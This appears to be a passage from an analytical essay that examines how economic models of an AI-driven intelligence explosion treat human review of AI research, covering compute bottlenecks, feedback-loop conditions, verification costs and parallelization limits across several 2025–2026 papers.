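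Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. This applies to tasks that AI hasn't learned yet, since each of them slows progress only temporarily. But a company that reserved final approval for people would permanently keep one task from being automated, however fast the others were.

### Review excluded by assumption

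If a company still required an engineer to approve every code change, the forecast would be the same whether each approval took a minute or a month, as in Davidson's earlier model after full automation.

Concluding that human review is unimportant would require estimates of how long people take to check AI's work, how often the company makes AI wait for them, and what would happen if the company stopped making it wait. Eth and Davidson examine two other obstacles in roughly this way: the fixed supply of chips for experiments and the months it takes to train a new model. They don't treat human approval as a third obstacle.

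They say their discussion covers what happens "by default", with companies pursuing what they see as their short-term interests and no social factors slowing the pace. They add that powerful people or institutions might coordinate to prevent this, and they recommend putting strong technical safeguards in place before anyone automates AI research. Under the default assumption, leaving out a government-ordered delay is reasonable. But a purely self-interested company might also want people to check its AI's work, because building on a model with a hidden flaw could be expensive. The assumption doesn't specify how much checking such a company would do.

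### Checking time inside the estimate of r

Human review enters these models through their data, because the historical estimates of r, like the one in Davidson's earlier model, include the time researchers spent checking one another's work.

This doesn't make r an estimate of the effect of review. If researchers always spend a fifth of their time checking, doubling the workforce doubles both the checking and everything else. Effort grows at the same rate as it would with no checking, so r is the same too, and we can't infer the amount of review from it. If the checking share changed over the years, r would reflect some of the change, but it would be mixed with everything else that affected productivity.

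The historical r can be a poor guide after full automation, depending on who checks the work. In the data, the number of checkers grew with the number of people whose work needed checking. If AI takes over the checking, this remains true and the historical r is still a fair guide. If people keep doing the checking, research labour grows with every software improvement while the number of checkers stays about the same, which did not happen during the period that produced the estimates.

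The effect of human review depends on how well extra research can make up for missing review. If the two combine with moderate substitution (ρ = 0 in the CES formula), review has a weight of one-fifth, and the number of reviewers is fixed, then the effective r is four-fifths of the historical one. A historical r of 1.25 becomes 1, and the acceleration disappears. If extra research is a poor substitute for review, even a small weight on review stops the acceleration. The data on r fit all of these cases equally well.

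### The bottleneck these models do debate

The same problem arises with experimental compute, which this literature discusses at length. Better software increases the number of AI researchers but not the number of chips available for their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how this affects the condition for acceleration. They relate labour and compute through the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ). When researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs uses about σ% more compute per researcher. The table gives their conditions in the notation of the research equation, with γ (gamma) as the weight on compute.

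| Elasticity σ | How labour and compute combine | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | More labour can make up for scarce compute | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Labour makes up for it partly | (1 − γ)·r above 1 |
| Below 1 | Compute sets a ceiling on research effort | β below zero |

In the last case, ideas would have to get easier to find as they accumulate. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI. So the plausibility of an explosion depends heavily on whether σ is above or below 1.

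To estimate it, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include product and operations staff as well as researchers. Wages come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where possible, and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and similar sources. For the price of compute, they use what cloud providers charged to rent the chips each company was probably using. The main estimates use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the periods they list for the four companies add up to only 25 years.

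The first specification treats research compute as a plain quantity. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that pay fell as a share of their research costs. This is what we would expect if compute can replace labour, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, is 2.58. On this evidence, a limited supply of chips wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

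Whitfill and Wu's second specification counts experiments instead, dividing research compute by the compute used for training. The reason is that a company that trains ever-larger models may need ever-larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. An experiment close to the size of the newest model cost far more in 2024 than in 2014, and its price rose faster than wages. Yet the companies kept spending a larger share of their money on compute, which suggests that extra staff couldn't replace experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which the model doesn't allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

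The two answers are therefore based on the same data about companies, wages and prices. They are based on different assumptions about whether a researcher in 2024, with many times the computing power of a researcher in 2014, could run many times as many useful experiments or only about the same number of bigger ones.

### How much weight the estimates can bear

The second estimate is particularly fragile because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of large experiments never changed, and that it could make the estimate badly wrong.

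It also complicates the comparison between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu note that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changes completely. However, their measure of research compute is training compute divided by three. Adding training compute therefore puts nearly the same quantity on both sides of the equation, which probably pushes the estimate of σ towards zero whatever its true value.

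The first answer has weaknesses too. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the estimate of σ from 2.58 to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. A different way of calculating compute prices gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that decides whether an explosion is plausible. With a standard error of about 0.1, it is also too close to 1 for the data to show clearly which side of the threshold σ is on.

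Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about getting around the shortage. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so AI researchers might keep getting more out of the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, however, a better algorithm makes the experiment and the full-sized model more efficient in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run doesn't change. Progress would then depend on whether AI researchers could learn enough from small experiments to keep improving large models.

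### From chips to reviewers

The reasoning behind the table still works if hours of human review replace research compute. If AI research can't go ahead without review, and the number of reviewers is fixed, research effort has a ceiling, and an r above 1 is no longer enough for progress to keep accelerating. Any model that adds a strict review requirement after full automation will give this result.

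In Whitfill and Wu's second version, learning from experiments a thousandth of the full size lets a company run a thousand times as many, but a fixed factor like this doesn't affect the conditions for an explosion. Similarly, a company that checked one code change in a thousand could get through a thousand times as much work with the same reviewers, but there would still be a ceiling on how much it could do. To avoid a ceiling, it would have to keep reducing the fraction it checked.

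The estimates of σ don't measure how well AI labour can replace human review. They measure how companies substituted between chips and staff, with reviewers counted among the staff. A company could have plenty of chips but too few people to review its code, or the reverse. The method also assumes that each company chose the cheapest mix of inputs. That is reasonable for renting chips, but it would miss review that a company did because of a law or because it distrusted its AI. Estimating how well AI labour replaces human review would require separate records of review hours over a period when their cost or availability changed.

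Eth and Davidson's proposed ways around the compute shortage also help less when the bottleneck is human review. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in half the time, but the engineer reading the results doesn't read any faster. Better AI tools might speed up the reading, but people could rely on them only as far as they trusted the AI behind them.

### How Forethought tests a drag

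Data, like compute, has been proposed as an obstacle. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines whether AI would run short of things to learn from. For each obstacle, it separates the effect on how long a step takes from the effect on whether the next step is shorter. This method is also useful for thinking about human review.

One obstacle is data quality. Companies now improve their training data by paying experts for demonstrations or by having AI replicate software that people have built. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist, which will be harder. Forethought argues that this makes the first and second steps beyond human level harder by roughly the same proportion. Every step might take 50% longer, but each would still be shorter than the one before if that was already the trend.

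Another obstacle, which Forethought calls the paradigm tax, is that AI may be worse at using techniques it has just invented. Today's AI understands current techniques partly because people have written millions of posts and code examples about them, and a new technique has none. AI companies can deal with this by improving how AI learns or by having AI write the missing examples, though either takes time and effort. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the whole explosion take more than twice as long.

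Forethought treats a related problem as more serious. Some algorithms work well only in models trained with more computing power, and computing power barely grows in a software intelligence explosion. If software would have improved only half as fast with training compute held constant, the estimate of r should also be halved. An r of 1.25 would fall to about 0.63, and progress would slow down. Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly block the explosion, though it classes the problem as a compute bottleneck.

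Human review could pass or fail the same test, depending on its form. The table starts from a process in which the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. It compares a delay that lengthens every doubling by half with a human evaluation that adds one month to each.

| | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | Thirtieth doubling | All thirty doublings |
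|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 16 days | 18 months | 5 hours | 20 months |
| Every doubling takes 50% longer | 24 days | 27 months | 7 hours | 30 months |
| One-month evaluation each time | 47 days | 28 months | 1 month | 50 months |

For the first ten doublings, the two delays add almost the same amount of time. After that, the proportional delay shrinks along with the work, while the evaluation takes up nearly all the time. Progress is still faster than at the start but has stopped accelerating. If software reached its limit after a 10,000-fold improvement, as GATE assumes, there would be only about 13 doublings and the difference would stay small. A company could also save time by evaluating less often and accepting a bigger jump in ability between evaluations.

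Forethought's argument that each step gets harder by the same amount may not hold for review either. Reviewers also have to learn new paradigms, and nobody has written textbooks on what the AI has just invented. AI companies can't improve how their staff learn the way they can with their AI. If each new generation of AI were stranger to people than the last, evaluations might take longer each time, and progress could slow down even with r well above 1.

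Forethought starts its explosion slightly before full automation, at "AI-human parity", when a company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. It estimates that the two together might make ten times as much progress as the humans alone. Removing the people would then cut progress by nine-tenths, so human time is still very valuable at this stage. Forethought expects people to become obsolete fairly deep into the explosion, and to help design training data and tests until then. It doesn't consider that the AI might have to wait for human approval.

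Human review is absent from the three models of what happens after full automation. Their equations and forecasts would stay the same if all human checking stopped at that point. A modeler could represent extra review by choosing a lower r, which would be a fair approximation if more research could partly make up for scarce review. A strict approval requirement or a fixed wait would need its own term, because whenever r is above 1, the models allow progress to keep accelerating until software reaches its limits.

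## The feedback-loop model of Cunningham and co-authors

Eth and Davidson's analysis starts once AI has taken over every research job. Cunningham and eight other economists built a model that also applies while people still do much of the work. They wanted to know whether the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is strong enough to keep progress accelerating. In September 2026, they tentatively concluded that it isn't yet, but that it seems to be getting stronger.

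In their model, human labour is one of several inputs to research, and a shortage of it could weaken the feedback. They do not model checking the AI's work separately from other labour.

### Elasticities and feedback loops

An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If raising the number of researchers by 1% raises the number of discoveries by 0.4%, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.4. In the research equation dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ, the exponents are elasticities, so 1% more research effort makes software progress λ% faster.

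Cunningham and colleagues draw the research process as a diagram of arrows. Each arrow runs from an input to something it helps produce, and has an elasticity. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one very weak arrow is enough to make the whole loop weak. Suppose that making software 1% more efficient makes AI 2% more capable, and that making AI 1% more capable speeds up software progress by 0.3%. The loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.3, or 0.6.

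Software also affects its own progress directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β, because past discoveries make the next one easier or harder to find. If this direct effect and the strength of the loop through AI add up to more than 1, the growth rate rises as software improves. Chan and colleagues estimated a β of 1.01, which makes the direct effect −0.01, so the loop through AI would need a strength above 1.01 for the growth rate to rise.

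A process that passes this test has self-sustaining acceleration: progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute, do not grow. The acceleration may not last, because the elasticities can fall as some input becomes scarce. Two of the economists say in a note for METR that they avoided the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it for anything from AI helping with AI research to AI doing all of it. Anthropic, for instance, uses it for an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously.

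Self-sustaining acceleration doesn't require full automation. The test for it holds the number of people fixed, so a company would have to pass it with the reviewers it already has.

### The three-part condition

To apply the test to real data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration then has three parts, which we can write as:

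r · u · v > 1

Here r is the returns to software research, the same λ/β as in the earlier models, u is the elasticity of research effort to AI capability, and v is the elasticity of AI capability to software efficiency. The loop gain is the product of all three.

Eth and Davidson's condition is a special case. If doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and research effort consists only of their work, u · v equals 1 and the condition becomes r > 1. As long as research also depends on people and experiments, u can be much smaller.

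### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

The calibration measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Judging from past models, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. This means that v, the number of points added by each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, is about 6.5.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate r from estimates that software efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort also triples every year, because staff numbers at leading companies and the supply of chips have each grown at roughly that rate. This gives an r of 1.

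With r at 1, doubling software efficiency has to double research effort to maintain the pace of progress. A doubling corresponds to 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15% in logarithmic terms (1 divided by 6.5), or about 17% in ordinary percentages. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 17% more productive.

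The economists have almost no direct evidence on how much a point really adds. For a rough estimate, they start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, Claude Code. At that time, studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they spread the fourfold productivity gain from Anthropic's March 2026 poll over those points:

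ln(4) / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point

The loop gain is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. Doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%, but it needs to rise by 100%. Productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points to meet the condition on average.

Even with a loop gain of 0.56, the feedback would eventually make software progress at least 2.3 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1 / (1 − 0.56)), if staff and chips kept growing steadily. Progress would then stay at that speed.

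### How reliable the calibration is

In the note for METR, the two economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They also say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The 9% could easily be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The fourfold figure is also for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. In a separate note, METR (2026) infers from the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, provided the code is as good as before. If the true gain were only twofold, each point would add about 4%.

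A fourfold gain for researchers also raises research effort less than fourfold, because experiments need chips as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If we give labour a weight of one-third, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. The loop would then have to be about five times stronger to sustain itself. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, puts the figure at five to ten times. But a fixed weight assumes that labour can partly make up for scarce compute, and Whitfill and Wu got contradictory estimates of whether it can.

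The 15% is also uncertain, because estimates of software progress differ widely. The table shows the threshold we calculated for four of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Software progress per year | What the estimate covers | r | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Main training stage, largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
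| 3 times (used in the calibration) | Main training stage | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages | 2.10 | 7% |

In the last row, even the published 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If research effort were growing faster than threefold, r would be lower and self-sustaining acceleration would be harder to reach. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may well be growing faster now.

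The 9% is an average over more than a year, which is perhaps its biggest problem. Each ECI point probably adds more now than it did in early 2025, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides newer evidence from an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that gain.

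By our calculation, a doubling of research effort between those two models would meet the 15% condition if the newer model scored no more than about 4.5 ECI points higher. But the productivity figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people's productivity is only part of research effort. The faster rise in benchmark scores is also inconclusive, because Anthropic's outside inputs weren't fixed and even a loop gain of 0.56 could eventually double the pace.

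METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. But thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can't judge how thoroughly METR looked at human review.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

METR's result may also not extend to messier work. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Lorica also notes that the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

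One version of Cunningham and colleagues' model separates narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities belong to the feedback loop, so AI's ability to improve algorithms could accelerate without a similar acceleration in the rest of the economy. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if they kept benefiting enough from better algorithms. They might not if, for example, practical skills depended on scarce data.

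Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as when the goal is to make a model less expensive to run. They expect less help with new model architectures, which take more resources to check. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which checking took few resources. Over about two days, an AI agent tried around 700 changes to the code for training a small language model and found about 20 that helped. Each test took about five minutes on one chip and produced a score, so nobody had to judge each proposal.

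Changes to the main training stage of a large model are much harder to test. Cunningham and Shetty note that finding out whether a change will work at full scale is expensive, so choosing one may require deep human thought. A person might therefore stay involved longest in the part of research where AI helps least.

A part of training that AI can't improve could limit the whole process, even if AI made large gains elsewhere. Suppose two parts of training use equal amounts of computing power. If AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient and can't improve the other, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, because progress speeds up and then stalls unless AI starts improving the other part too.

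The idea of costly checking is close to a term for human review, but Cunningham and colleagues use it only to predict which algorithms AI will improve. They don't distinguish checking that uses computing power from checking that takes people's time. A month-long test on thousands of chips that needed no human attention would count as costly checking, and so would a month of reading by an engineer.

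### Where people appear in the model

Human labour can become a bottleneck in the model if AI can do only some parts of research, perhaps because it lacks taste. Then u falls, since a more capable AI adds little to research effort while people are still working on the remaining parts. This bottleneck comes from limits on what AI can do, and Cunningham and colleagues don't discuss people who delay the work because they distrust it.

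Cunningham and co-authors don't commit to a formula for how people, AI and experiments combine, because they think researchers understand too little about how human and AI abilities differ. They need only u, which they hope to measure directly. A shortage of reviewers could lower u, but without such a formula the model can't predict by how much.

One way they suggest to estimate u is from a company's spending. If the company keeps its costs as low as possible, u should equal the share of its research budget spent on running AI, multiplied by a factor for how much the AI's quality matters relative to its quantity. Existing estimates imply a factor between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, the company would have to spend just over half its research budget on running AI to meet the 15% condition. There is hardly any data on the actual share.

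The spending method could partly account for human review. If AI produced more work than people could check, the company might hire more reviewers or pay them more. A larger share of the budget would then go to people, and the estimate of u would fall. But if the company left the work waiting for approval, its wage bill might not change, and the estimate would not reflect the delay.

An appendix to the paper describes an experiment that did involve a human reviewer. AI agents tried to make a small language model called NanoGPT train faster, and the researchers compared the cost of the agents' improvements with the cost of human ones. The maintainer of a public contest for speeding up NanoGPT judged whether the agents' changes were acceptable. The agents' costs include the computing power for running them and their experiments, but apparently not the maintainer's time.

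Two other passages mention people's role without adding it to the equations. In the first, Cunningham and colleagues note that automatability doesn't imply automation. They count research as automatable when AI can make improvements autonomously, at least as well as people and at the same cost, so a company could reach that point and still keep its reviewers. They list a company's decision to automate as something to model in future, and such a model could include human review as an optional step.

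The second passage is about political and social barriers. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even small obstacles to selling or using new models could reduce revenue, leaving companies with less money for chips. This would weaken an economic feedback loop in their model, which the calibration leaves out partly because it works more slowly. If a government required approval before a company could use a model internally, research might slow long before revenue did.

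### The missing request for review time

Cunningham and colleagues also list data they would like AI companies to publish. They most want to know how fast software efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research spending is split among people, data, experiments and running AI, and how many technical advances come from AI. They ask for staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately, and suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

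None of the requests covers the time people spend reviewing AI's work. The closest are a randomised trial of how more capable AI affects productivity and a comparison of spending on people, AI agents and mixtures of the two. Both would presumably include some review, but the results wouldn't show whether people in a mixed team spent their time checking code or choosing experiments.

The model therefore represents human review through human labour and u, so anyone who expects more review has to assume a lower u. This applies both before and after full automation, because human labour stays in the equations throughout. The notes accompanying Paradigm's *RSI Simulator*, a web game based on the paper, differ on this point. They list human researchers among the inputs that might hold progress back, but for an AI better than any human researcher they mention only compute and data.

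Lowering u is a poor way to represent a fixed wait before each new model. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration includes no delay between building an AI and using it, so it leaves out what Ord calls the generation time.

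## Models that give human checking or coordination its own term

Several models from 2026 have a separate term for human checking or something close to it. Two have a term for people checking the AI's work, but they concern productivity and don't calculate a takeoff speed. Two others deal with takeoff, but their terms cover coordination, delay and lost gains, and human checking is at most one part of these.

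### Who checks the improvement

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers on AI systems that improve themselves or their outputs and asked who validates each improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite determines whether a change is an improvement, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, no person reviews anything.

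These arrangements would need different terms in a takeoff model. The hours spent reviewing every change grow in proportion to the amount of work, while a deployment decision adds something closer to a fixed wait before each new system, and a closed loop needs no review term.

Nearly all the surveyed papers have a human on the loop. This may not reflect practice at the leading companies because, as Chen and colleagues point out, outsiders see only what those companies publish.

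The survey also suggests that self-improvement works best when something outside the model, such as a compiler or proof checker, checks the answers. Without outside feedback, language models largely can't correct their own reasoning, and trying can make their answers worse. This is good evidence that automated research needs checking, but weaker evidence that people have to do it, since many of the checks are software.

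### Human effort per decision

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats a task as a series of E decisions and adds up the work that people still have to do:

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) · E

H is human effort, and ν (nu) is the share of decisions that are new, meaning the AI can't reliably guess what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. The other three terms are the effort per decision that goes into verifying the AI's output, correcting its mistakes and breaking the task into pieces it can handle.

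A task twice as long therefore needs twice as much human effort. Better AI lowers the effort per decision, but total effort still grows with task length unless all four terms fall to zero. Liang calls the equation "essentially bookkeeping", because the assumptions already make each part of the effort proportional to E.

Verification has its own term, but it accounts for little of the human effort. In a simulation where 30% of decisions are new, people spend 0.84 units of effort per decision. Correcting mistakes takes about 0.49 units, specifying what they want takes 0.3, and verification takes only 0.05. With a more capable AI that catches most of its own mistakes, the total falls to 0.36 units, of which specification still takes 0.3.

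Both burdens may be lighter in some parts of AI research. Liang accepts that human effort can stay constant when the goal is fully specified and a machine can check the result. Karpathy's experiment with automatically scored changes to training code comes close to meeting these conditions, but choosing a new research direction does not.

The evidence for the model is indirect. Liang cites a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The explanation offered is that their tasks contained many new decisions, but this was inferred from the result without measuring ν. The tools were also much weaker than today's.

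### Does checking have to grow with the work?

Liang assumes that meaningful verification requires people to inspect at least a fixed fraction of the output. Random sampling seriously undermines this assumption. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen code changes and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all changes are faulty, whether there are 10,000 changes or ten million.

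Liang accepts that a trusted AI would need less verification, but argues that learning how far to trust it takes experience in proportion to the size of the task. The sampling example shows that this isn't always true. The assumption is more plausible when a few faults could do serious harm. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten faulty changes, reviewers have to read about a quarter of the batch, however large it is. The amount of review therefore has to grow with output if a company can tolerate only a fixed number of faults, but not if it can tolerate a fixed rate of faults. Both calculations assume that reviewers recognise a fault when they see one.

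The model also has a formula for how often people need to check the work. If each step of a job succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step job succeeds only 37% of the time. To keep the chance of success between checks at 80% or more, people have to check every 22 steps. At 99.9% reliability per step, a check every 223 steps is enough.

Liang writes that checks become less frequent only logarithmically as AI improves, but under the formula their frequency falls much faster. Each extra nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) makes checks about ten times rarer, and Liang expects each nine to take roughly the same engineering effort.

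This decline matters more for takeoff than the finding that effort is proportional to the size of the task. The amount of work a fixed number of people can supervise is H divided by the effort per decision. Human effort therefore limits the rate of work at any given level of AI, but people can supervise more and more work if AI research keeps reducing the effort per decision.

Coordination between people could slow progress further. In Liang's model of teams, everyone has to integrate what their colleagues' AI systems produce, so more productive AI creates more integration work. With illustrative numbers, AI that multiplies each person's output by ten reduces the best team size from 100 people to 18, but the project finishes only 1.8 times as fast. If AI took over the integration, the same formula would have the project finish 3.2 times as fast.

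The model doesn't yield a takeoff speed. When Liang discusses AI improving itself, H can stand for the AI's own thinking as well as its human overseers'. If the AI can supply its own judgement, the human limit disappears. Insights still have to come one after another, but an AI that thinks 100 times faster than a person could reach in a few days the insights that would take a person a year.

Liang thinks the framework is most likely to fail if AI systems start to learn during a task, as people do. The share of new decisions would then shrink as the work went on, and the effort of specifying them could grow far more slowly than the task. Liang believes that no current system can learn this way and that doing so would require a new architecture.

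In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), people also keep a share of the work, but because of limits on AI's ability rather than a lack of trust. The paper's model separates how efficiently AI does a research task from the share of tasks it can do at all. The formula for that share keeps it below 100%, so AI research is never fully automated.

### The cost of reviewing failures

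If people review an attempt only after the AI has finished, they also spend time on attempts that they reject. Suppose that reviewing an attempt takes a fraction v of the time a person would need to do the task, and that an attempt succeeds with probability p. For each accepted result, the review time as a share of the time needed to do the task by hand is:

review time = v / p

AI saves people time only if p is greater than v, even if running the AI costs nothing. The table assumes that a review takes a fifth as long as doing the task by hand, and that the AI starts over after each failure.

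| Reliability of each step | Steps in the task | Attempts that succeed | Review time compared with doing the task by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 37% | 55% |
| 99% | 200 | 13% | 149% |
| 99.9% | 200 | 82% | 24% |

In the second row, people would finish sooner if they did the work themselves. Cheaper computing power wouldn't help, because it wouldn't reduce the human time required.

A company can avoid much of this review time by checking the work in stages or by using automatic tests to discard bad attempts before anyone reads them. As reliability approaches 100%, review time falls to a fifth of the time needed to do the work by hand, so each hour of human work produces at most five times as much, as in Amdahl's law. The calculation helps show which tasks are worth giving to AI, but it leaves out the feedback from better AI to faster research, so it doesn't predict a takeoff speed.

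### Can people afford to check?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem to the whole economy. They expect the main constraint on growth to be people's capacity to verify what AI does, once intelligence itself is abundant. Their equation for work whose results data can capture is:

L_m = T_m + s_v · L_a

L_m is the total supply of this work, T_m is human time, L_a is AI labour and s_v is the share of AI labour that people can verify. The remaining AI labour adds nothing useful. Companies may still use it, which consumes resources and can create hidden risks, such as a security flaw in code that passes every test.

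The cost of verifying a task is:

c_H = w · t / S

Here w is the reviewer's wage, S is the reviewer's experience and t is the time until the true outcome becomes known. This time can range from milliseconds, for an error caught by a compiler, to years, for an investment in a start-up. People verify a task only if the cost of doing so is below a budget, B.

The time in this formula includes both reading the result and waiting until the outcome is clear, because the reviewer is responsible for the result throughout. The wait doesn't delay production, so a month-long evaluation of a new AI system would make verification more expensive without holding up the system.

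Catalini and colleagues give two reasons why verification will remain scarce. Reviewers gain experience by doing routine work, which AI is taking over, so there may be fewer good reviewers in future. The most experienced ones may also raise their prices faster than they get through the work.

However, what counts as human verification is partly a matter of definition. The model uses the term only for checks that nobody can yet reduce to a measurement. Once a check becomes measurable, like a software test, it counts as ordinary work that AI can do. Any remaining verification is therefore human by definition, but the definition doesn't determine how much will remain.

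### A share is not a ceiling

Catalini and colleagues' equations are more permissive than their claim that verification capacity strictly caps the value the economy can get from AI. Because s_v is the share of AI labour that people can verify, not a number of hours, people who can verify half of a million units can also verify half of a billion. The model then combines the verified labour with human judgement using moderate substitution (ρ = 0 in the CES formula), which puts no ceiling on output.

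The verifiable share, s_v, can shrink as reviewers lose experience. But if AI labour tripled in a year while s_v fell by a tenth, the amount of verified AI labour would still grow 2.7-fold. Although the text says that verification can't keep up with AI labour and that people will have to rely on sampling, no equation makes growth in AI labour reduce s_v, which would happen if the supply of review hours were fixed.

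Human review is therefore mostly a cost in the equations. A larger budget raises s_v, except for tasks that nobody can verify at any price. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to set the budget too low because other people bear much of the harm from mistakes. They recommend liability rules and mandatory insurance to give companies a reason to spend more.

A company might instead have AI do the verification. The model uses whichever is cheaper, human or AI review, and the cost of AI review falls towards zero as computing power grows. But Catalini and colleagues argue that an AI checker built like the AI it checks will miss the same errors, so they add a penalty that makes AI drift away from human intentions faster when AI does the checking.

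Shared blind spots are a reasonable concern, but the size of the penalty for them is an assumption, and it might be much smaller if the checker came from a different developer or had different training. More importantly for takeoff speed, the penalty doesn't restore the limit on verification. AI checkers still raise the measured share of verified work, and the damage appears later as wasted resources and hidden failures, so a company could remove the delay without solving the safety problem.

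The model can't produce a takeoff speed because AI doesn't do research in it. Knowledge, K, grows through people's research and through the time they spend steering and verifying AI:

dK/dt = δ · K · (human research time) + β · (steering and verification time)

The constants δ and β set how much each term contributes. The second term reflects that human review can speed up automation, an effect the takeoff models leave out. An engineer who corrects a faulty code change also produces an example the next model can learn from.

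### Coordinating AI researchers

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds a different limit to the research equation. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different parts of a problem and combine their results. We can write this as:

effective research effort = min(E, P)

E is the raw amount of research effort. P is "parallelization technology", which is anything that lets many researchers divide and coordinate their work, such as software that manages teams of AI agents. If P is lower than E, adding researchers achieves nothing until P improves.

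Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times. A good enough simulator would let them run many of the tests at once, which would raise P. AI research has similar limits, since some computations have to wait for earlier ones and a million AI researchers would need to avoid repeating one another's work.

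To see the effect on takeoff, we can use the smaller of E and P in the research equation, with r at 1.25. After full automation, E doubles each time software efficiency doubles. If P at least doubles too, progress accelerates as usual. If P is the tighter limit and rises by between 74% and 100% with each doubling of software efficiency, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. Growth is steady if P rises by 74%, and slows if P rises by less.

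This gives a condition for acceleration but not its speed, because researchers have barely studied how fast P improves. Trammell thinks that P has usually kept up with research effort. He also expects a large one-time increase when AI takes over research, because copies of an AI can share code, experiment logs and even the same starting context. He still considers a technological explosion likely after full automation.

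The model leaves no tasks to humans, so it doesn't include human review. But P would be a natural place to add it. If a fixed number of people had to approve each result before other AI researchers could build on it, P would stop growing, however well the AI systems coordinated with each other.

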